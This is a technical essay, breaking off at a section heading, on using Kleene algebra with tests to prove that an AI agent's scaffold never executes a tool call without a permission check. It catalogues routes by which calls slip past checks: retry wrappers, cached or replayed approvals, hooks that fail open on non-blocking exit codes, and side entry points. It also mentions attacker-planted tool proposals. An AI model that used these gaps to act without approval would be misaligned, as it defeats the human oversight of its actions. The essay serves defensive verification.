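# Using Kleene algebra with tests to check that an AI agent cannot call a tool without a permission check

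## What has to be shown: a permission check before every tool call

Kleene algebra with tests (KAT), developed by Dexter Kozen, is an equational theory of programs with branches and loops. Its equations can express that a program never performs a certain action unless a certain condition holds, and a computer can decide whether such an equation is true. The requirement that an AI agent never call a tool without a permission check has this form. An agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program around it, the agent scaffold, which calls the model in a loop, reads its output and carries out the actions the model proposes. A tool call is an action with effects outside the model, such as writing a file or sending a message. The permission check is the scaffold's code that decides whether a proposed tool call may run, and an approval is state recording that the pending call has passed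 this check. A bypass is a path through the scaffold that executes a tool call without an approval in force, and the proof must show that no bypass exists.

### The agent loop

The language model never touches a tool itself. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, point out that the model only produces structured output, and that a regular, deterministic program performs the actual call. Suppose a customer asks an agent to cancel an order. One pass through the loop then goes like this:

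1. The scaffold sends the model the conversation so far, together with descriptions of the available tools.
2. The model emits text, part of which names a tool (say, one that cancels orders) and gives its arguments.
3. The scaffold parses the text into a proposed tool call. If the text contains no proposal, the scaffold returns it to the user as the answer and the loop ends.
4. The permission check allows or refuses the proposed call, perhaps after asking a person.
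5. If the check allows the call, the scaffold executes the tool and adds the result to the conversation. Otherwise it adds a notice of refusal.
6. The scaffold calls the model again.

OpenAI's *running agents*, a guide to the company's software kit for building agents, presents this loop as the kit's core concept, with approvals built on it. The check in step 4 takes various forms. In the beta feature that GitLab's *Agent tool governance* describes, administrators choose whether each tool runs without asking the user, requires the user's approval, or is blocked. If the user rejects a call, the agent receives a rejection signal and may try something else.

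This division of labour makes a proof easier. We can prove little about what the model emits, which may be anything, including a proposal that an attacker planted in a web page the agent has read. But everything from the parsing onwards is ordinary code, so a proof can allow for any proposal and still establish what the code does with it.

### How a call gets around a correct check

Even a correct check doesn't help on a path that skips it, and working scaffolds have more paths than the six steps above. Retries are the simplest case. Suppose a tool call times out and a wrapper around the tool executes it again. If the wrapper sits below the check, the second execution happens without a new permission check, even though the first may well have succeeded. *LEANGUARD* (2026) presents a guard for tool-using agents with a rule that it may allow a change at most once, even if the agent retries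 after an uncertain response.

Cached approvals are harder to classify. According to OpenAI's *human in the loop*, a person who approves a pending call can choose to keep the same tool approved for the rest of the run. If they do this when approving the cancellation of one order, they also approve any later cancellations in that run without seeing them. That may be what they wanted. It is a bypass only if each call must be approved separately, so whoever writes the requirement has to specify whether that is the case.

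Such decisions can also outlast the session in which they were made. OpenAI stores them in the run's saved state, and they still apply when the run resumes. TanStack AI, a programming library, has a mode that keeps no record of its own on the server. TanStack's *approval flow processing* explains that in this mode the server rebuilds the pending approvals from a message history that the client supplies. The server validates the history, but the mode does not guarantee that replays are prevented or that an approved call runs exactly once.

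The error handler determines what happens when the check itself breaks. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can install hooks, which are scripts that run at set points, such as just before a tool call. Anthropic specified in 2025 documentation that a hook blocks the call by exiting with code 2, while execution continues after any other error code. A permission script that crashes with code 1 therefore does not block the call, although another check still might. Anthropic has since explained that a hook that exits normally with no output does not approve a call, which still goes through the normal permission flow. A third-party guide, claude.nagdy.me, describes a newer setting that makes a failed hook block the action, though on most events the default is still to proceed. GitLab chose the opposite default, so the agent gets no tools if the lookup of rules keeps failing.

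Finally, a tool may have a second entry point, such as a test endpoint, a scheduled job or a subordinate agent with its own list of tools. Adam and colleagues face a similar problem because their design relies on tool developers to wrap every effect in a sandbox. A developer may skip the sandbox and call the underlying function directly, so Adam and colleagues add a static analysis of the tool's code to catch this.

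### Policy, computation and paths

Verifying an agent's permissions involves three separate questions: whether the policy is right, whether the check computes that policy correctly, and whether every path to a tool call goes through the check. Answering one does not settle the others, but people tend to conflate them when they call permissions "verified".

A policy can be wrong even when all the code works. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a compiler that turns written policies into gates for tool calls. One rule it extracted from a retail policy would, if enforced naively, have made every retail conversation in the benchmark unwinnable, and the compiler needed an extra check to repair it. A gate that enforced the original rule on every path would have enforced the mistake too. A policy can also be too permissive. Under GitLab's rules, a tool runs without a prompt by default if no level of the configuration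 has a rule for it. The check has still worked correctly in that case, and whether the default is wise is a matter of policy.

Proving that the check computes the policy involves only one component, and such proofs already exist. *LEANGUARD* uses the proof assistant Lean to show that, for every history of events, the evaluator returns true exactly when the history satisfies the policy's formal interpretation. Missing evidence counts as an error and cannot produce an authorization. Many checks have no such proof because they are themselves language models. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) measured the errors of such checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code over 1,116 task runs, which is useful but does not prove that they compute the policy.

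The paths to each tool call still have to be checked, and even work that includes proofs tends to rely on assumptions about them. *Agenra* (2026) has an authorization core with properties proved in Lean, but it lists the Python code that forwards each call to the core as a trusted part. It also trusts the human reviewers, since the monitor establishes that an approval exists and uses it up, but not that the reviewer judged well. *Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that blocks sequences of calls that drift beyond what the user authorized. It explicitly assumes that every relevant action passes through the controller, and its guarantee does not cover actions that bypass it. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) compares enforcement mechanisms in a table with a column for the assumptions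 behind each guarantee.

KAT addresses the question about paths and no other. A check that approves everything would pass the proof without difficulty.

### Complete mediation and the reference monitor

Computer security has had names for this requirement since the 1970s. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, Anderson (1972) described a reference monitor, which checks every reference by any program to data, devices or other programs against a list of authorized references. Anderson required that the mechanism be tamper-proof, that the system always invoke it, and that it be small enough to analyze and test completely.

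The second condition has a corollary. Anderson argued that any programs that run with the monitor suspended are part of the security apparatus and must meet the same conditions. The report's example was a Honeywell computer whose hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. The operating system's supervisor, acting on the user's behalf, mostly ran with that confinement switched off. Counting the supervisor as part of the monitor would save the principle, but the supervisor had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse. The designer of a scaffold faces the same problem on a smaller scale if a retry wrapper can execute tools on its own authority.

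Saltzer and Schroeder called this requirement complete mediation in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). The system must check every access to every object for authority, including during initialization, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. They also advised scepticism towards any proposal to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. For an AI agent, these principles cover error handlers, resumed sessions and cached approvals.

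Testing cannot establish complete mediation. Anderson made this point about "tiger teams", groups that set out to demonstrate the weaknesses of commercial computer systems. Such a team can reveal flaws, but if it finds none, the security of the system is still unknown. This is the reason to seek a proof that covers all paths at once.

### Which requirements a monitor can enforce

A reference monitor watches a program run and steps in when necessary. In 2000 Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, asked which policies a mechanism of this sort can enforce at all. Schneider represents a run as a finite or infinite sequence of steps, and a policy as a predicate P on sets of runs. Since the mechanism has nothing to go on except the steps taken so far, the policy has to meet three conditions:

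- The verdict on a run depends on that run alone. There is a predicate p on single runs such that P(S) holds exactly when p(σ) holds for every run σ in the set S.
- Later steps cannot redeem a bad beginning. If p(τ) is false for a finite run τ, then p(τσ) is false for every continuation σ, because the program might have stopped at τ.
- A violation shows up after finitely many steps. If p(σ) is false, then p is already false for some finite beginning of σ.

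Policies that meet these conditions are safety properties. Informally, a safety property requires that some "bad thing" never happens, where a finite stretch of the run is enough to reveal the bad thing. Schneider showed that execution monitors can enforce only safety properties, but they cannot enforce all of them. For example, "nobody waits longer than ten seconds" is a safety property that no monitor can enforce, because a monitor cannot stop time from passing.

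The requirement on scaffolds is a safety property, because a run violates it as soon as the scaffold executes a tool call with no approval in force, and nothing that happens afterwards can undo the violation. By contrast, "every approved call eventually runs" is not a safety property, since any unfinished run might still include the missing call. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies the analysis to agents, where a gate must decide before an irreversible action. Given reliable answers to the questions in its rules, such a gate can enforce exactly those safety policies that permit at least one run and whose acceptable beginnings it has enough memory to recognise. Ray's example of a policy it cannot enforce is that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment, because the gate has to release or block each payment immediately. A mechanism able to hold payments back until the confirmation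 arrived could enforce this policy.

Schneider specifies safety properties by security automata. A security automaton has a set of states, some of them initial, a set of input symbols (here, the steps of the scaffold) and a transition function that gives the possible next states for each state and symbol. It rejects a run at the first step for which it has no transition. Schneider's own illustration has two states and forbids sending a message after reading a file. The same design, adapted to "no tool call without an approval", looks like this:

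| Step of the scaffold | From "no approval" (initial state) | From "approved" |
|---|---|---|
| receives a new proposal from the model | stay | go to "no approval" |
| check allows the pending call | go to "approved" | stay |
| check refuses the pending call | stay | go to "no approval" |
| executes a tool call | no transition: reject | stay |
| anything else | stay | stay |

Suppose the model proposes to delete a file, the check allows it and the scaffold deletes the file. The automaton is now in "approved". The model then proposes to delete a second file, which takes the automaton back to "no approval". This time the check crashes, and an error handler executes the call anyway. The automaton has no transition for executing a call from "no approval", so it rejects the run.

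The table allows retries. Executing a call leaves the automaton in "approved", so a wrapper may repeat the call until the next proposal arrives. If approvals are single-use, the entry for executing a call from "approved" should be "go to 'no approval'", which makes an unchecked retry a violation. *Agenra* follows this stricter rule and uses up the approval before the tool runs.

A security automaton can be run beside the program. *Trident* (2026) does this for agents, using a monitor to check the conditions of a finite-state policy automaton before each tool call. But the monitor must receive every relevant step. Schneider lists this among the assumptions of the approach, with complete mediation as one way to satisfy it. He warns that there may be many ways to send a message, some buried deep in the program, and that the definition of "send" must include them all. A run-time monitor therefore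 assumes that every tool call reaches it, which is what has to be shown. The alternative is to analyse the program before it runs. Schneider notes that if the analysis proves that no run can violate the policy, no run-time mechanism is needed.

### What KAT offers, and whether anyone has used it on agents

KAT provides this second kind of analysis. It represents the scaffold as an expression built from actions and tests, and the requirement as an equation between two such expressions. A program can decide whether the equation holds. If it doesn't, the difference between the two sides contains a path that reaches a tool call without an approval.

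Six searches in early December 2026, four of preprints and two of the wider web, found no published application of KAT to an agent scaffold, though a search of that size could have missed one. KAT has a precedent in networking. *Kleene Algebra* (2025) describes NetKAT, a variant that models how networks forward data and can verify which machines can reach which others. The closest work the searches found was *From Inference Routing to Agent Orchestration* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which describes how to compile routing and permission policies for agent workflows from a single source language. It cites NetKAT for its design philosophy of restricting a language enough to keep verification decidable, but its own language has no loops and leaves the agent loop to other software.

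Researchers have already applied other formal methods to agents. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) finds that most of the automated verification it covers relies on model checking, which exhaustively explores the states of a formal model. Winston, Winston and Just (2026) use a logic solver to check tool use against policies in *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*. *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (2026) uses the query language Datalog to enforce policies, including chains of approval, at run time.

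The closest related work is *Agentproof*, in which Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026) ask the same question about paths. Their tool extracts workflow graphs from four agent frameworks, deletes every node where a human reviews the action, and searches for sensitive tools that are still reachable. Any tool it finds can be reached without human review. Of 18 workflows they wrote themselves, 55% violated a policy requiring this review, but that figure does not estimate the rate in deployed systems. Anyone proposing KAT for the same task therefore has to explain what it adds to a graph search. Because there is no published case to draw on, the scaffolds in the worked examples below are invented for illustration.

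## The algebra: programs as expressions with tests

A proof in KAT is an algebraic calculation, like rewriting x(y + z) as xy + xz. Kozen introduced the theory in a 1997 paper that joined two older systems. Kleene algebra, the algebra of regular expressions, handles sequence, choice and repetition, and Boolean algebra handles conditions. The paper later won Kozen a prize for work in logic, and the announcement, SIGLOG's *Winner of the 2022 Alonzo Church Award* (2022), mentions its result that every program with while loops, however deeply nested, can be simulated by a program with a single loop. Programmers had long known this, but Kozen proved it by calculating with equations.

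### Actions, tests and operations

KAT has two kinds of basic symbol. A primitive action, such as p or q, is a step that may change something. A primitive test, such as b or c, is a condition that is true or false at a given moment, and evaluating it changes nothing. A few operations build everything else:

| Expression | Meaning for programs | Meaning for tests |
|---|---|---|
| pq | do p, then q | b and c |
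| p + q | do p or q, by free choice | b or c |
| p* | do p any finite number of times, possibly none | no effect, since b* = 1 |
| 1 | do nothing and succeed | true |
| 0 | fail | false |
| ¬b | undefined for actions | not b |

The star binds most tightly, then sequence, then +, so ab* + c means (a(b*)) + c.

A test can appear anywhere in a program, where it acts as an assertion. If the test is true, the run continues unchanged. If it is false, the whole run is discarded, including the steps before the test. An expression therefore describes a set of candidate runs, and its tests remove the ones that could not have happened. The same symbol can mean both "then" and "and" because asserting b and then c keeps exactly the runs in which both hold.

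Because bc means both "b and c" and "b, then c", nothing may change the state between the two tests. The textbook *Kleene Algebra* points out that this fails in concurrent programs, where another thread can act between them, and describes a variant that keeps the two meanings apart. In an agent scaffold, the permission check is an action because it may change the state by asking a person and recording the answer, but reading the recorded approval is a test.

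### Branches and loops

Ordinary code has no free choice, but choice and tests together give the usual constructs:

- "if b then p else q" is bp + ¬b q
- "while b do p" is (bp)* ¬b

The first expression either asserts b and does p, or asserts ¬b and does q. Only one of the assertions can succeed, so only one of p and q can run. In the second, each round asserts b before doing p, and the final ¬b ensures that the loop ends only when b is false.

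*Kleene Algebra* gives the example of a program that finds the largest whole number i whose square is at most n. It sets i to 0, then increases i by 1 while (i + 1)² ≤ n. If z sets i to 0, p increases it by 1, and b is the loop condition, the program is z (bp)* ¬b. The star allows any number of rounds, but the tests rule out all but one. When n = 10, a run that stops after two rounds fails the final test ¬b, because i is 2 and 3² ≤ 10. A run that attempts a fourth round fails the test b at i = 3. Only the run with exactly three rounds passes every test, and it ends with the correct answer, 3.

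The textbook first writes this program in plain Kleene algebra, with one action for observing that the condition holds and another, unrelated action for observing that it fails. Kleene algebra has no law that makes these actions opposites, so KAT represents them as a test b and its negation ¬b.

### The axioms

The tutorial *Kleene Algebra with Tests* (Kozen, 2012) sets out the axioms. Below, p, q, r and x stand for any expressions, and b, c and d for tests. p ≤ q is shorthand for p + q = q. Since + is choice, this means that q allows everything p allows.

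- The semiring laws govern choice and sequence. Choice ignores order, grouping and repetition: p + q = q + p, p + (q + r) = (p + q) + r and p + p = p. Sequence ignores grouping, p(qr) = (pq)r, and distributes over choice on both sides, p(q + r) = pq + pr and (p + q)r = pr + qr. For the constants, p + 0 = p, 1p = p1 = p and 0p = p0 = 0.
- The star laws govern repetition. Two of them say what p* contains: 1 + pp* ≤ p* and 1 + p* p ≤ p*. The other two are conditional: if q + px ≤ x, then p* q ≤ x, and if q + xp ≤ x, then qp* ≤ x.
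- The Boolean laws hold for tests alone. Among them are bc = cb, bb = b, b + ¬b = 1, b¬b = 0 and b + cd = (b + c)(b + d).

The algebra has no law pq = qp for actions, because sending a message and then deleting the draft differs from deleting the draft and then sending the message. The law p0 = 0 is less intuitive, because it equates a program that acts and then fails with one that fails at once. This is suitable for describing finished runs, but not for studying what happened before a crash.

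The conditional star laws serve as induction rules. The premise of the first is that x contains q, and that putting a p in front of anything in x gives something already in x. Then x must also contain q preceded by one p, by two, and so on, which is what p* q ≤ x expresses. The star laws also imply p* = 1 + pp*, which means that repeating p amounts to either stopping now or doing p once and continuing.

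Every test b satisfies b ≤ 1, because asserting a test can only remove runs. The operations also preserve the order, so if p ≤ q, replacing p with q inside a larger expression gives a result at least as large.

### Deriving a program equation

Suppose a program contains "while b do p", followed immediately by "while b do q". The second loop should never do anything, because the first ends only when b is false. The axioms confirm this:

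| Expression | Reason |
|---|---|
| (bp)* ¬b (bq)* ¬b | the two loops in sequence |
| (bp)* ¬b (1 + bq (bq)*) ¬b | unfold the second star |
| (bp)* (¬b + ¬b b q (bq)*) ¬b | distribute ¬b over the choice |
| (bp)* (¬b + 0 q (bq)*) ¬b | ¬b b = 0 |
| (bp)* (¬b + 0) ¬b | 0 followed by anything is 0 |
| (bp)* ¬b ¬b | drop the 0 |
| (bp)* ¬b | ¬b ¬b = ¬b |

The last line is the first loop alone. The same calculation, without the unfolding, removes an "if b then q" in the same position.

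This proof no longer works if an action r comes between the two loops. The fourth line needed ¬b and b side by side, but the expression now contains ¬b r b, which no axiom reduces to 0 because r might make b true. The same problem arises in a scaffold that tests for an approval, calls the model again and then executes a tool, because what the test established may no longer hold after the call.

### Guarded strings

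So far we have only considered whether an equation can be derived. To ask whether it is true, we need to give each expression a meaning, which is usually a set of possible runs. Chen and Pucella's *A Coalgebraic Approach to Kleene Algebra with Tests* traces the notation for these runs to Kaplan's 1969 work.

An atom assigns true or false to every primitive test, so n tests give 2ⁿ atoms. With tests b and c, for instance, b¬c is the atom in which b is true and c is false. A guarded string alternates atoms and actions, starting and ending with an atom. It records one finished run by listing which tests held at the start, the first action, which tests held after it, and so on.

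In an example scaffold fragment, the test g holds when an approval is in force, the action x executes the pending tool call, and the action d tells the model that the call was refused. The program "if g then x else d" is written gx + ¬g d. Because g is the only test, the atoms are g and ¬g.

The action x by itself has four guarded strings, because either atom may precede it and either may follow. The test g has just one, the atom g on its own. To put two expressions in sequence, join each string of the first to each string of the second that begins with the atom on which the first ended, and write the shared atom once. So gx keeps only those strings of x that begin with g. The other branch works in the same way, and + takes both sets together:

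- g x g
- g x ¬g
- ¬g d g
- ¬g d ¬g

In the third of these, an approval takes effect because the scaffold reported a refusal. No sensible scaffold behaves like that, but the expression doesn't rule it out. With a second test, there would be four atoms before the action and four after it, so the list would grow to 16.

A loop can have infinitely many guarded strings. Let k run the permission check. The program (¬g k)* g repeats k until it has an approval. Its guarded strings are g, ¬g k g, ¬g k ¬g k g, and so on, one for each number of rounds. They don't include the run in which approval never comes, because every guarded string is finite. A loop that can never stop, "while 1 do p", has no guarded strings. This matches the axioms, by which its expression, p* 0, equals 0.

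### What Kozen and Smith proved

A program can also be understood, more familiarly, as something that changes a computer's memory. A relational model has a set of memory states and interprets each action as a relation, a set of pairs that each contain a state before the action and a possible state after it. It interprets each test as the set of states in which the test is true. Sequence composes two relations, + takes their union, and the star composes a relation with itself any number of times.

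In 1996 Kozen and Smith proved that these views fit together. For any two KAT expressions e and f, the following statements are equivalent:

1. The equation e = f follows from the axioms.
2. The expressions e and f have the same guarded strings.
3. The expressions e and f denote the same relation in every relational model.

Proving that the first statement implies the others is routine, because the axioms can be checked one at a time. The converse, completeness, is harder to prove. The proof uses only the laws of KAT to rewrite each expression until its tests are sums of atoms and its guarded strings can be read off as ordinary text patterns. It then applies an earlier completeness theorem for plain Kleene algebra. *Kleene Algebra* illustrates the difficulty with the expressions (p + b)¬b and p¬b. They differ as text patterns because only the first allows b followed by ¬b. Multiplying out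 the first gives p¬b + b¬b, and the Boolean laws remove the impossible term b¬b, leaving p¬b.

*Kleene Algebra with Tests and Coq Tools for While Programs* (Pous, 2013) formalises this proof in the proof assistant Coq, which checks every step. The rewriting nearly always makes expressions exponentially longer, so Pous used it only to prove the theorem and wrote a separate algorithm to decide whether equations hold.

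KAT's practical benefit for someone checking a scaffold is that a failed proof yields a counterexample. In many other proof systems, a failed search is inconclusive because a better search might still find a proof. In KAT, if an equation does not follow from the axioms, some guarded string belongs to one side and not the other. That string is a concrete run that lists each action and the value of each test. Pous's tool prints such a string when a check fails.

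Let x be the execution of a tool call and g the test that an approval is in force. The expressions x and gx are not equal, so testing for an approval before executing the call is not redundant. The expression x allows the run ¬g x g, which starts with no approval in force, executes the call, and ends with an approval in force, but gx does not allow it.

The theorem guarantees a relational model in which a run like this occurs. One can build the model from the strings themselves, using a construction that Kozen gives for execution traces in general. The model describes a machine whose memory is a log of its run so far. Each action appends its name and some atom to the log, and each test checks the last atom. Every guarded string of a program is a possible run of this machine. The real scaffold may not allow all of these runs. As Pous observes, if an equation holds for a particular program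 but does not follow from KAT, any proof of it has to use additional properties of that program's actions.

### Hoare logic as equations

Programmers often state what a piece of code guarantees as a Hoare triple, named after Tony Hoare. The triple {b} p {c} means that if b holds when p starts, and p halts, then c holds at the end. In KAT this becomes

bp¬c = 0,

which says that no run starts with b true, performs p and finishes with c false. Kozen gives two other forms, bp = bpc and bp ≤ pc, and leaves it as an exercise to show that all of them are equivalent. It takes three short steps:

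- If bp¬c = 0, then bp = bp(c + ¬c) = bpc + bp¬c = bpc.
- If bp = bpc, then bp ≤ pc, because b ≤ 1 gives bpc ≤ pc.
- If bp ≤ pc, then bp¬c ≤ pc¬c = p0 = 0.

The form bp = bpc matters most for permission checks. It expresses a guarantee as the claim that testing c after b and p is redundant. The same idea can express that an approval is in force at a given point in a scaffold, by stating that inserting the test g there does not change what the program does.

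Hoare logic has its own rules for deriving triples. Kozen (1999), in *On Hoare Logic and Kleene Algebra with Tests*, showed that KAT subsumes the propositional part of Hoare logic, which covers sequences, branches and loops but not the rule for assigning values to variables. Ordinary equational reasoning can therefore replace the propositional rules. For example, by the loop rule, if one round of the loop preserves c, then the whole loop does too: from {bc} p {c} it follows that {c} while b do p {¬b c}. Kozen's tutorial proves this rule as follows.

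1. The hypothesis is bcp ≤ pc, and the goal is c (bp)* ¬b ≤ (bp)* ¬b ¬b c. Tests commute and repeating one has no effect, so it is enough to show c (bp)* ≤ (bp)* c.
2. The last star law says that if q + xp ≤ x, then qp* ≤ x. Put c for q, bp for p and (bp)* c for x. What remains to be shown is c + (bp)* c bp ≤ (bp)* c.
3. Since bb = b and tests commute, cbp = b(bcp). By the hypothesis, this is at most bpc.
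4. The left side of step 2 is therefore at most c + (bp)* bp c, which equals (1 + (bp)* bp) c. By the second star law, that is at most (bp)* c.

Programmers call c a loop invariant. With it, we can extend a fact about one pass through an agent's loop to a conversation of any length, without limiting the number of tool calls.

KAT can also derive valid inferences that the rules of propositional Hoare logic cannot. For example, if {c} if b then p else p {d} holds, then so does {c} p {d}, because both branches run p. In KAT, the proof is one line: bp + ¬b p = (b + ¬b)p = p.

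### Uninterpreted actions

None of these calculations depended on what p does. KAT treats actions such as p as uninterpreted symbols, so an equation that follows from the axioms holds whether p sends an email or does nothing. Kappé (2025), in *On Propositional Program Equivalence*, explains that this makes the method practical. No algorithm can decide in general whether two programs are equivalent, but an algorithm can decide whether they are equivalent under every interpretation of their basic steps.

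Such equations can be far from obvious. Kappé's example is a pair of programs that visit the nodes of a binary tree in order, using a stack to remember the nodes still to be visited. One has three loops and the other has one. Let s be the set-up, b the test that there is a current node, and c the test that the stack is not empty. Let f store the current node and move to its left child, and let h take a node off the stack, visit it and move to its right child. The programs are equivalent because

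s (bf)* ¬b (c h (bf)* ¬b)* ¬c = s ((b + c)(bf + ¬b h))* ¬(b + c)

holds for all actions s, f and h and all tests b and c. The equation requires no knowledge of trees or stacks, so it also holds for any other program with the same arrangement of loops and branches.

Many true statements about programs depend on what the actions do. If p sets i to 0 and b tests whether i is 0, then b always holds after p, so pb = p. This equation does not follow from the axioms, because p has guarded strings that end in ¬b. A proof that uses it needs the equivalent assumption p¬b = 0. Similarly, to exclude the odd run ¬g d g from the scaffold fragment, someone has to read the code for d, confirm that reporting a refusal never creates an approval, and add the assumption ¬g d g = 0. If that person misreads the code, the assumption excludes a run that the scaffold can perform, and the proof may miss a bypass.

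## Translating an agent scaffold into an expression

The fragment gx + ¬g d covers a single decision. Before proving anything about a scaffold, someone has to turn all of its code into an expression, and no calculation in the algebra will reveal a mistake made on the way. The work has four steps:

1. List the actions that matter. Find the lowest-level function that produces the outside effect, and write x wherever anything calls it. Then add the permission check and whatever else can create or cancel an approval.
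2. List the tests, meaning the conditions that decide whether the code reaches a tool call. If a condition does some work of its own, as "if ask_user(call)" does, split it into an action that asks and a test that reads the answer.
3. Write each branch and loop as an expression.
4. Merge the remaining code into as few actions as possible.

The term "lowest-level" in step 1 matters because of retries. If x stood for a wrapper that retries after a timeout, two executions of the tool would appear as one x, and the analysis could not detect that the second ran without a permission check.

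A program can do much of this translation. In *CF-GKAT*, Zhang, Kappé and colleagues (2024) built a front end that reads C code, keeps its control structure and turns nearly every other statement into an opaque action. For their experiments, they replaced each action with a numbered call to one dummy function and each condition with a numbered call to another. They could convert 807 of the 1,425 functions in GNU Coreutils, a collection of standard Unix commands. The tool would have to support more of C, such as switch statements, to convert more of them. Agent developers mostly work in other languages, so for now they would have to write a new front end or translate by hand.

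### The example loop

Here is a small scaffold, invented for illustration, with a symbol beside each line that gets one:

```
def run_agent(conversation):
    reply = call_model(conversation)        # m
    while has_tool_call(reply):             # c
        check_permission(reply)             # k
        if approved(reply):                 # g
            result = run_tool(reply)        # x
        else:
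            result = refusal_notice(reply)  # d
        conversation.append(result)
        reply = call_model(conversation)    # m
    return reply
```

The inner branch is g x + ¬g d. With the check before it and the model call after it, the loop body is k (g x + ¬g d) m. The loop repeats while c holds, and one model call comes before it, so the whole scaffold is

m (c k (g x + ¬g d) m)* ¬c.

The line that appends the result to the conversation has no symbol of its own because it is part of the m that follows. The first m does not include this line, but m is uninterpreted, so the same symbol can stand for the step with or without it.

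The two tests give four atoms. If the agent makes one approved tool call and then answers the user, the run might be this guarded string:

¬c¬g m c¬g k cg x cg m ¬c¬g

The first m produces a proposal, k approves it, x executes it, and the second m produces an answer without a tool call. The approval has lapsed by the end of this run. The expression also has a run in which the approval still holds at the end, because nothing so far specifies how m affects g.

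Many programmers would write this loop with the exit in the middle. The program calls the model and leaves the loop if there is no tool call; otherwise it checks permission, acts and starts again. That version translates to (m c k (g x + ¬g d))* m ¬c. The star axioms imply p(qp)* = (pq)* p. Substituting m for p and c k (g x + ¬g d) for q shows that the two versions are equal, so anything proved about one holds for the other.

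### Merging code without losing runs

The expression must contain every run that the scaffold can perform, but it may also contain runs that the scaffold cannot perform. This is called over-approximation. If no run of the expression is a bypass, then no run of the scaffold is one either. An extra run may cause a false alarm, which takes time to investigate, but leaving out a run may hide a real bypass.

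Uninterpreted actions make the rule easy to follow. Smolka, Foster and colleagues (2020) point out in *Guarded Kleene Algebra with Tests* that the runs of an uninterpreted action include whatever a real action might do to the tests. A single symbol can therefore replace a thousand lines of prompt formatting and logging, provided that those lines contain no tool call or anything else the requirement mentions, and that control enters only at the top and leaves only at the bottom.

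Deleting code from the expression is riskier than merging it. Suppose a scaffold tests for approval (g), waits until a rate limit allows another request (p), and then executes the tool (x). The expression g p x includes runs where the approval expires during p. Deleting p gives g x, which leaves those runs out. Anyone who deletes p assumes that waiting never affects an approval, and has to check this in the code like any other assumption.

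The translation can safely leave out a limit on the number of turns, such as the one Anthropic lets developers set when they build on its agent loop. The Kleene star has no limit, so the expression includes every run the limit allows, plus some longer ones.

A scaffold on a server may loop forever, waiting for the next user. A "while 1" loop equals 0, so the scaffold's translation has no runs, even though the real program keeps executing tools. Adding a branch where the process may stop fixes this. The example loop doesn't need one, because any m may produce an answer without a tool call, so every unfinished run can still finish.

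### The model's choice as a test

The model decides whether the loop continues. This decision could be translated as the test c, as in the example loop, or as a free choice, where after each m the run either repeats the loop or stops. Free choice gives the expression m (k (g x + ¬g d) m)*.

The test c doesn't restrict the model. Because m is uninterpreted, c may be true or false after any model call, whatever happened before. So the example loop covers a model that never calls a tool, one that calls tools a thousand times, and one that follows an attacker's instructions from the fourth turn onwards. Any run of the free-choice version becomes a run of the example loop, with the same actions and the same values of g, if we set c to true before each k and to false at the end.

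The difference appears when the code reads the same output twice. Leave approvals aside for a moment and consider a scaffold that first runs the check if there is a tool call, and later executes the call if there is one and otherwise shows the user the answer (o). With tests, this is

(c k + ¬c)(c x + ¬c o) = c k c x + c k ¬c o + ¬c o.

The fourth product, ¬c c x, is 0, so x never runs without k. If the model's choice is treated as a free choice instead of a test, the scaffold becomes (k + 1)(x + o), which multiplies out to kx + ko + x + o. The lone x is a bypass that the real code does not have, and it appears because the translation drops the fact that both branches depend on the same condition. Treating the model's choice as a test avoids this false alarm and matches how the code is written.

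### Guarded KAT

If we write the model's choice as a test, the scaffold is a deterministic program, meaning that the outcomes of the tests determine what it does next. Guarded Kleene algebra with tests (GKAT), which Smolka and colleagues developed as a fragment of KAT, is an algebra for such programs. It has the same actions and tests as KAT, but combines programs only by sequence (written e; f), if-then-else and while loops. This excludes free choice between programs, as in x + d, and free repetition, as in x*, but still allows + between tests.

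Every GKAT program has the determinacy property, which means that if two of its guarded strings agree on their first n atoms, they also agree on their first n actions, or both end at the same point. The branch g x + ¬g d has this property, but x + d does not, because its strings g x g and g d g start with the same atom but have different first actions.

The restriction matters little here. If a translator doesn't know which of two things the code will do, it can write an uninterpreted action followed by "if t then p else q", with a test t that nothing else reads, which again allows both. Losing inequalities matters more, because p ≤ q abbreviates p + q = q and GKAT has no such sum of programs. The restriction also lets a computer compare GKAT programs in nearly linear time if the number of tests is fixed.

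GKAT also helps justify treating a language model as a mere symbol, even though models sample their output and a set of possible runs contains no probabilities. Smolka and colleagues also interpret actions as random steps, each giving a probability distribution over the next state. They prove that two GKAT programs have the same guarded strings exactly when they behave identically under every such interpretation. So an equation between two scaffolds, proved without assuming anything about m, holds for whatever distribution the model samples from.

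### Several tools, several calls

If the scaffold and the requirement treat all tools alike, a single x can stand for three tools or three hundred. The expression needs more symbols only where the treatment differs. Suppose reading a file needs no permission but writing one does. Let w be the test that the pending call writes, and let o now perform a read. The loop body before the final m becomes

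w k (g x + ¬g d) + ¬w o.

One test per class of tool works well for two or three classes. Separate tests for reading, writing and sending already produce eight atoms, including one for a call in all three classes and one for a call in none. The alternative is a variable with finitely many values. Zhang and colleagues add such variables to GKAT and call them indicator variables. A program can only set an indicator to a fixed value or compare it with a fixed value. An indicator v for the class of the pending call has the values read, write and send.

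No action can change an indicator, so the model call m cannot set v. Instead, the translation has to check ordinary tests after m and use them to set v: if w then v := write, else if s then v := send, else v := read. v then keeps its value while the permission check runs, whereas an ordinary test might change at every action. This rules out many false alarms, but only if nothing in the real scaffold changes what v records. In Anthropic's agent kit, a hook can rewrite a call's arguments before the call runs, and one example in the documentation redirects file writes to a sandbox directory. An indicator can still safely record the tool's name, but if it records whether the file is in a permitted directory, the translation has to set it again after the hooks.

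A model may also request several calls in one reply. Let b be the test that some of them are still waiting, and let p take the next one. If the scaffold handles them in turn, it needs an inner loop:

m (c (b p k (g x + ¬g d))* ¬b m)* ¬c

### Retries, early exits and exceptions

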